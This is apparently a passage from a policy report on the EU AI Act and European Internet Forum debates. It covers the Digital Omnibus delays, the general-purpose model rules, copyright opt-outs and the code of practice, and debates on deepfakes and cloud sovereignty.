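### What the Digital Omnibus changed

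The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for systems with listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products, including the lung scan software, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the main reasons were the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The delay may help our software company for more than a year. If the software is lawfully on sale before August 2028, the company can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

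Industry groups had wanted a deeper change. The Act divides its list of product laws into two sections. Products under Section A, including medical devices, must meet the AI requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, the EU writes matching requirements into the product laws instead. The *Q&A* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association, defended a proposal to move everything in Section A to Section B, but acknowledged opposition from certification bodies, civil society, trade unions and parts of the Commission.

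Lawmakers moved only machinery. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the medical technology industry association MedTech Europe, attributed this to "sustained pressure from Germany" and said the association had not got the result it sought for medical devices. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) said machinery makers would no longer face a double conformity assessment, saving a typical small firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Both parts of that claim seem overstated, because the Act already provided for a single assessment, and some of the cost will return when the Commission adds matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, which it must do by August 2028.

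Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, argued that a move to Section B would not have changed what device developers must do, because the same requirements would have gone into the device rules. Its members earn money from certification, but its argument about the substance of the requirements is sound. A single law could still help with Cobbaert's complaint, because companies and assessors would have one text to interpret.

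The Omnibus offers a more limited remedy for products that stay in Section A. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of duties. For the lung scan software, the Commission might decide that the device rules on risk management are good enough but keep the AI Act's rules on training data. Makers may also test high-risk AI products in real conditions before sale and outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards and the device rules on testing.

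The supply of notified bodies remains a worry. Those already approved for medical devices can assess the AI requirements for 18 months from July 2026, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This temporary arrangement ends about six months before the duties for devices begin. A single application can cover both laws where the device rules allow it.

The Commission also proposed revising the medical device rules in December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the revision would make those rules the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act with a limited role. This is close to the single route that the industry wants, but the firm notes that the detailed rules and standards would have to be ready before August 2028.

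## Generative and general-purpose AI in the debates from 2023 to 2026

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended purpose. A language model can draft emails, summarise medical notes and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants it for. Under the proposal, the model itself would have had no risk category, but a small company that built a hiring tool on it would have become the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document training data it had never seen.

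Irina Orssich of the Commission made a related argument at an event run by SME Europe, not by the Forum. According to SME Europe's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, she favoured including general-purpose AI in the Act because users might be unable to meet the high-risk requirements. Voss, who opened the event, wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk uses. The two aims are hard to combine because a duty on the model applies before anyone knows what customers will do with it.

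The Council proposed a compromise in its December 2022 position. General-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use would have to meet adapted versions of the high-risk requirements, unless the provider ruled out all such uses in its instructions. The Mozilla Foundation had already held an online debate about the problem on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

No known Forum debate was specifically about general-purpose models. The closest were a 2023 panel on generative AI and copyright and a 2025 debate that was also mainly about copyright but covered the code of practice.

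### The negotiation over foundation models

Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, created separate duties for providers of "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. These providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data for bias, and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties did not depend on the size of the model.

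Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, proposed three tiers of rules in October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by an umbrella group for AI companies, describes the first tier as transparency requirements for all foundation models and the second as further requirements for "very capable" ones. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

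France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* described the talks as deadlocked. The three governments wanted binding rules for the uses of AI and codes of conduct for the models, at first without penalties. They argued that the risk comes from how AI is used, and worried about European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. But a company that uses a model often cannot repair it. If a model ranks men's CVs higher because of its training, an employer can detect this and stop using it, but only the developer can retrain it.

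Forum members also lobbied in their own names during the negotiations. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies that declares an affiliation with the Forum, published an industry statement in November 2023. The statement is evidence of what those companies wanted, but it was not part of the Forum's debates.

The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 kept binding duties for models but reduced the tiers to two. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from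 theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common way to estimate a model's total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trained on). With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters comes to about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the threshold, and one with 400 billion comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above it. The rule is practical because developers can estimate the total before training starts, but the total does not directly measure danger. The Act therefore lets a provider contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

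### June 2023: generative AI, art and copyright

On 28 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, Tudorache chaired a Forum panel called "Generative AI, Art & copyright: from creative machines to human-powered tools". He was already negotiating the Act with the Council, and Parliament's additions included the summary of copyrighted training material.

The speakers included Grégoire Polad, director general of the Association of Commercial Television and Video on Demand Services in Europe (ACT), and Brigitte Vézina of Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences. An AI developer also took part, but neither ACT nor Creative Commons names the developer, and no report of the event has been found. ACT (2023) announced that Polad had spoken but did not set out his position. ACT's members own large programme archives and have an obvious interest in deciding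 who may train AI on them, but this does not establish what he argued.

According to Creative Commons' *CC Joins Key AI Panel in Brussels* (2023), the panel discussed training, transparency, safeguards and the works that AI tools produce. Vézina said her organisation had long studied how AI could help people build on and add to the commons, the stock of works that anyone may reuse. She wanted sharing to be "inclusive, equitable, reciprocal and sustainable". "Reciprocal" is probably the important word, because many people who use the organisation's licences are happy to share but ask for credit in return, and a model trained on millions of works cannot easily give it. The account does not record whether she asked for any change to the Act.

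Creative Commons described itself as the only civil society speaker "present to defend the public interest". It lists the other panellists as rightholders and a developer, which fits its claim to be the only civil society speaker. Its claim that it alone defended the public interest is more debatable, because rightholders would argue that the public also benefits when creative work pays.

The day before the panel, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, was guest of honour at the Forum's summer reception. The Forum's event report covers her remarks on digital skills, cross-border projects and the difficulty of implementing the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but does not mention AI.

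### 2025: Voss, the opt-out and the code of practice

Voss hosted a Forum event on AI and intellectual property in 2024 and a follow-up in 2025, "AI Multilateral Discussions – Connecting the Bubbles". The bubbles were bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, which he thought were working on AI governance without enough contact with one another. The report on the 2025 event is undated, but the speakers discussed the code of practice as a draft, so it took place before the final version came out on 10 July.

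Much of the discussion depended on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining. This means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material, and the Commission considers that it can cover AI training. Rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights, but for material on the open internet they must do so in a machine-readable way. For example, a newspaper can add an instruction to its website's robots.txt file, which automated crawlers check before they collect pages. Rightholders cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

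The opt-out has practical limits. If somebody has copied the newspaper's article to another site that lacks the instruction, a crawler may collect it there. Opting out today also does not remove the article from a model that a company trained last year.

Article 53 of the AI Act builds on this rule. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template for the summary, providers list the largest sources of scraped material, in most cases the top 10% of web domains by volume, but not individual works. A photographer with a small website may therefore never learn whether a model was trained on her pictures.

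According to the European Internet Forum's event report, Sabina Tsakova, deputy head of the Commission's copyright unit, defended this system, calling the EU's copyright framework robust and the opt-out pivotal in giving rightholders control over training. The Commission was preparing a feasibility study for a register of opt-outs. A register might solve the problem of copied articles if it identified works and not just websites. Tsakova added that enforcement would still follow existing legal routes. If a company ignores an opt-out, the rightholder will usually have to sue in a national court, because the AI Office checks whether a provider has a suitable policy and does not rule on individual works.

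Voss was less satisfied. He thought generative AI could undermine existing rights and that current initiatives, including the draft code, fell short. He wanted developers and the creative sector to negotiate, and warned that legislating without a consensus might deepen the divide between them.

João Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, questioned whether the opt-out could serve both AI research and creators' pay. He said the EU's rules put most of the burden on model providers and left gaps for the people who assemble datasets and for downstream users. A provider may use data that another organisation collected years earlier, and may know little about which opt-outs that organisation respected. He also pointed out that what models produce can raise copyright problems, as training does. The Munich Regional Court agreed in November 2025,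 when it held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

Quintais doubted that more licensing would give authors meaningful pay. The event report does not include his reasons, but one likely reason is that publishers and record companies often hold the rights, so a licence fee may not reach the person who wrote the book or song.

Quintais also said that successive drafts had diluted the code and that providers were hesitant to endorse it. The final text supports his claim of dilution on at least one point, because it omits the third draft's request that providers seek information about whether datasets from other organisations respected opt-outs. The gap he had identified for dataset creators therefore remains open.

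The European Internet Forum's programme for the debate listed Chi Onwurah, a British MP who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, but the event report does not mention her.

### Where the code stands now

*The European Union's AI code of practice*, which Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) wrote for Parliament's research service, sets out how the code explains ways for providers to carry out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code is also a stopgap, and *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes it as an aid to compliance while outside bodies write technical standards.

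Seven MEPs who had worked on the Act as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs also objected to the drafts, in a letter covered by Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They complained that assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". When the final version appeared, Benifei and McNamara welcomed it as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

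The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data, to respect robots.txt and other common opt-outs, to reduce the risk of infringing outputs, and to give rightholders a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

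Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign, such as Meta, has the same duties but must show in some other way that it complies. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) noted, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027. The Commission's power under the Act to fine providers started in August 2026.

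Voss pursued his complaint about copyright by drafting a report on generative AI for the European Parliament (2025). The European Parliament (2026) later adopted a resolution on the subject, but such a resolution cannot change the law. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in September, states that the EU still has no intellectual property legislation specific to AI. The opt-out that Tsakova defended therefore remains the main rule.

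### April 2025: abusive AI-generated content

On 9 April 2025 Lina Gálvez, a Spanish S&D member, hosted a breakfast on "Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content". The European Internet Forum's programme divided the subject into the sexual exploitation of children, intimate images of women made without their consent, and fraud against older people.

Microsoft had published a report with the same title in July 2024, and Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, was one of the speakers. The shared title makes it likely that Microsoft helped frame the event, but there is no public record of who suggested the debate.

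According to the European Internet Forum's *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content* (2025), Linde accepted that technology companies contribute to both the problem and the solutions. She described Microsoft's work with non-profit groups, its awareness campaigns and its use of watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify an image as AI-generated. She wanted the EU to enforce and update its laws, and to make it a crime to remove a watermark, which would target the people who remove them more than the companies whose tools make the images.

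Yordanka Ivanova, by then at the Commission's AI Office, also emphasised marking and labelling. Besides the labels on deepfakes, the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. These measures help most against fraud and political deception, where the harm depends on somebody believing the fake, and much less against sexual deepfakes, which humiliate the woman depicted even if they are labelled.

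Ivanova also pointed out that the Act prohibits manipulative and exploitative AI, especially when it affects vulnerable groups. The ban on apps that make fake nudes came later, in the Digital Omnibus. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes without consent by June 2027.

Gálvez cited two figures, which the event report conflates. They match a 2023 analysis by the company Security Hero, which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people in those were women. She thought that existing EU laws helped but that lawmakers should keep reviewing them.

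The journalist Marie Bröckling, who had made a documentary about deepfake pornography, went furthest in assigning responsibility. She wanted to hold everyone in the chain accountable, from app developers to payment companies. Payment companies are a sensible target, since a paid app cannot easily operate without them even if its developer is anonymous or outside the EU. Bröckling said many victims do not know the images exist because people share them secretly, and that perpetrators act from a mixture of ignorance, malice and opportunism. She also asked for support for the underfunded groups that help victims find and remove images.

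Jos Bertrand, president of the European Senior Organisation, spoke about older people who lack digital skills and are losing access to face-to-face services, which leaves them more exposed to fraud. He asked for easy ways to report abuse and for a regular role for civil society in making the rules.

### Investment, energy and the cloud

Once the Act was law, the Forum spent more time on what Europe would need in order to build and run AI. Benifei opened its 2025 series on AI with a debate on investment and on preparing for the Act. Sioli spoke for the AI Office, alongside representatives of small firms and of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include large American companies. According to the Forum's introduction to the debate, the EU's Court of Auditors had concluded that Europe needed more, and better focused, investment in AI.

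Other debates covered AI in telecoms networks, with speakers from Cisco and Deutsche Telekom, and AI's effect on energy and climate. The Forum organised the energy debate with the European Energy Forum. The European Internet Forum's programme included Shell, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the International Energy Agency, but no environmental group.

Worries about the Act also came up. At a breakfast about the 2024 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting in Riyadh, Bulgarian S&D member Tsvetelina Penkova reported wide support abroad for regulating AI. According to the European Internet Forum's event report, she also found concern that too much regulation would stifle innovation.

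In 2026 del Castillo opened a debate on cloud sovereignty. Most companies train and run AI on rented computers in large data centres, and American firms own much of that capacity. The Commission was preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act in response. Del Castillo blamed Europe's shortage of capacity on limited energy and water, a fragmented market, and permits that take up to nine years. She said member states often differed more in how they applied the permit rules than in the rules themselves.

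Thibaut Kleiner, a Commission director, said the EU wanted to at least triple its data centre capacity, at a cost of over €200 billion. The proposal would also define sovereign cloud services in law and encourage public bodies to prefer European offers in sensitive sectors. According to the European Internet Forum's event report, he put Europe's imports of cloud services at €286 billion a year. That figure probably includes software and other digital services, since the research firm Synergy valued the whole European cloud infrastructure market at about €61 billion in 2024.

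Industry speakers disagreed about what sovereignty should mean. Aude Le Tellier of the French defence and technology company Thales described S3NS, a joint venture that runs Google's cloud technology under Thales's control. She said that Google has no access to customers' data and that the service is immune from the US Cloud Act, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. Mikkel Brun Naesager of CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, wanted to reserve the word "sovereign" for services that no foreign power can access or shut down. S3NS may be better protected against foreign access than against a foreign shutdown, because it still relies on Google's technology.

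Guido Lobrano of ITI wanted buyers to judge providers by their security, transparency and governance, not their nationality. He warned that excluding foreign firms would raise costs and slow the adoption of AI. Le Tellier, however, thought the lack of an EU definition was already slowing adoption, because organisations with sensitive data did not know which services they could safely use. Both could be right, since a clear definition would help a hospital or ministry choose a provider but could leave it with fewer and more expensive choices if the criteria were strict. The effect would depend largely on how many uses count as sensitive, a category Lobrano wanted to keep narrow.

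Henric Skalberg of the IT company Advania, which sells sovereign cloud services, wanted the definitions to be binding in public procurement. He also warned that exemptions for small firms often fail because larger clients pass their own compliance requirements down to those firms.

On 3 June 2026, Connect Europe (2026), a telecoms industry association whose members build networks, welcomed the general direction of the Commission's proposals. It argued that a European cloud would also need better networks.

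The Forum has also run lunchtime classes on technology for MEPs' assistants and Parliament staff. The AI class in March 2025 paired Ajit Jaokar, a visiting fellow at Oxford, with Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, according to the European Internet Forum's *A series of monthly sessions for MEP assistants, advisors and EP staff* (2024). In May 2026 an expert from Gen Digital, which sells consumer security software, taught a class on AI-driven scams. The latest known AI event is a class on robotics on 2 July 2026, with speakers from NVIDIA and the robot maker Agile Robots. In its description of the class, the Forum recommends simulation platforms, which NVIDIA sells, as a faster and cheaper way to train robots. A Commission official facilitated each of the 2026 classes, so staff could also question someone who didn't work for the companies.
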